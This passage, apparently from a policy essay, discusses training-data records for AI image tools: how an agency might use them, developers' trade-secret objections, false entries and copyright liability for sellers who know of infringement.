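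An agency that received the Midjourney record would have good reason to hesitate before putting the mascot on a national cereal box. It could pay a lawyer to search for similar characters, ask her to start again in Firefly, or have her draw the mascot without AI. It might accept the same record for a school poster without further checks. The Firefly version looks safer, but someone may have uploaded the owner's character to Flickr and wrongly marked it as public domain.

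If the owner complained after the boxes were in the shops, the record would settle some of the argument about how the mascot was made, though it would not reduce the €40,000 claim. The agency could tell its insurer the same day which tool had made the picture, and the owner's lawyers would know which developer's training records to ask for. The agency would also know not to count on an indemnity.

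It is mostly up to the developer to supply the three or four entries she cannot fill in. Developers already run filters and could say so in one sentence. They are also the only party that can test a model for copying once and report the result to everyone.

### Trade secrets

Developers say that even partial disclosure helps their rivals. In its appeal against the Californian law, xAI argued that an incomplete account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. Contracts with suppliers can also limit disclosure. Microsoft withholds the names of its private data suppliers in its *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* because the deals are confidential, and promises to add more information if both sides agree to make it public.

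The objection has some force against a list of datasets, since a well-chosen mixture of data can be valuable, but less against the minimum record, in which a developer would disclose only that it had licensed some pictures and scraped others. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the Californian law, points out that even that law does not require companies to publish their source code or models.

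Secrecy about crawlers is harder to defend because website owners need a crawler's name to block it, as the AI Accountability Lab notes.

A developer with a real secret could show its records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the auditor's conclusion. It could also write future contracts that allow it to name its data suppliers. Neither step would reveal its data mixture.

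### False entries

A developer could also lie or make a mistake. Outsiders sometimes discover a hidden model, as they did with Composer 2, but claims about licences are much harder to check. The AI Office can fine a developer for an incorrect summary, and California could probably act under its unfair competition law. Neither checks every summary, so many false entries would go unnoticed.

Even so, a specific false statement is useful to the person who relied on it. If Adobe's statement that it did not crawl the web were untrue, a customer could quote it in court, whereas "may use filtering" makes no definite claim to quote. A good form should rule out vague answers but accept "unknown". Blankvoort and colleagues advise developers to say when they have no information, so that readers do not have to guess what a blank means.

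Intermediaries should not vouch for facts they have only copied. The freelancer would write "according to Midjourney's summary of 17 March 2026" next to her statement about the training data, and vouch only for the tool, the prompts and the edits. If the summary turned out to be false, she would still have repeated it accurately and named its source. But she would be responsible for the lie if she had used Midjourney and written "Firefly".

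### Knowledge that makes a seller liable

A lawyer might advise the agency not to ask for a record, because ignorance can sometimes reduce its liability. In Britain, businesses can infringe copyright by selling something they know to be an infringing copy, as Clifford Chance explains. In the United States, an innocent infringer can owe far less than a wilful one, and Microsoft's indemnity depends on what the customer should have known. A record that lists scraped pictures and lawsuits could hurt the agency on all three points.

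The danger is smaller than it looks, because the record mostly contains general facts. An agency may know that Midjourney scraped websites without knowing that a particular mascot copies a character from a small-press comic. MadVapes won its battery case in North Carolina despite having similarly general knowledge, and a careful agency could make the same argument about a picture.

An agency with a policy of never asking its freelancers about AI might look as bad to a court as the Hangzhou platform that refused to review uploads. In the United States, wilful infringement can include deliberately ignoring an obvious risk, so the policy could expose the agency to more liability than the record would.

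The record will sometimes contain a specific warning, for instance that a model often draws a particular film character when a user asks for a mouse. An agency that read this and sold an image of a mouse without checking it would be in a worse position than one that had never seen the warning. It should be, because it had been told what to look for and could have checked in ten minutes.

A legislature could make honest records safer to keep by providing that general entries about training data do not by themselves prove that a seller knew a particular output was a copy. Courts could still treat specific warnings as evidence of that knowledge. Until such a law exists, the freelancer should state only what she did and saw. A note such as "Image search on 3 March, no close match" is evidence of care, but she should not promise "original work" because she cannot check that it is.
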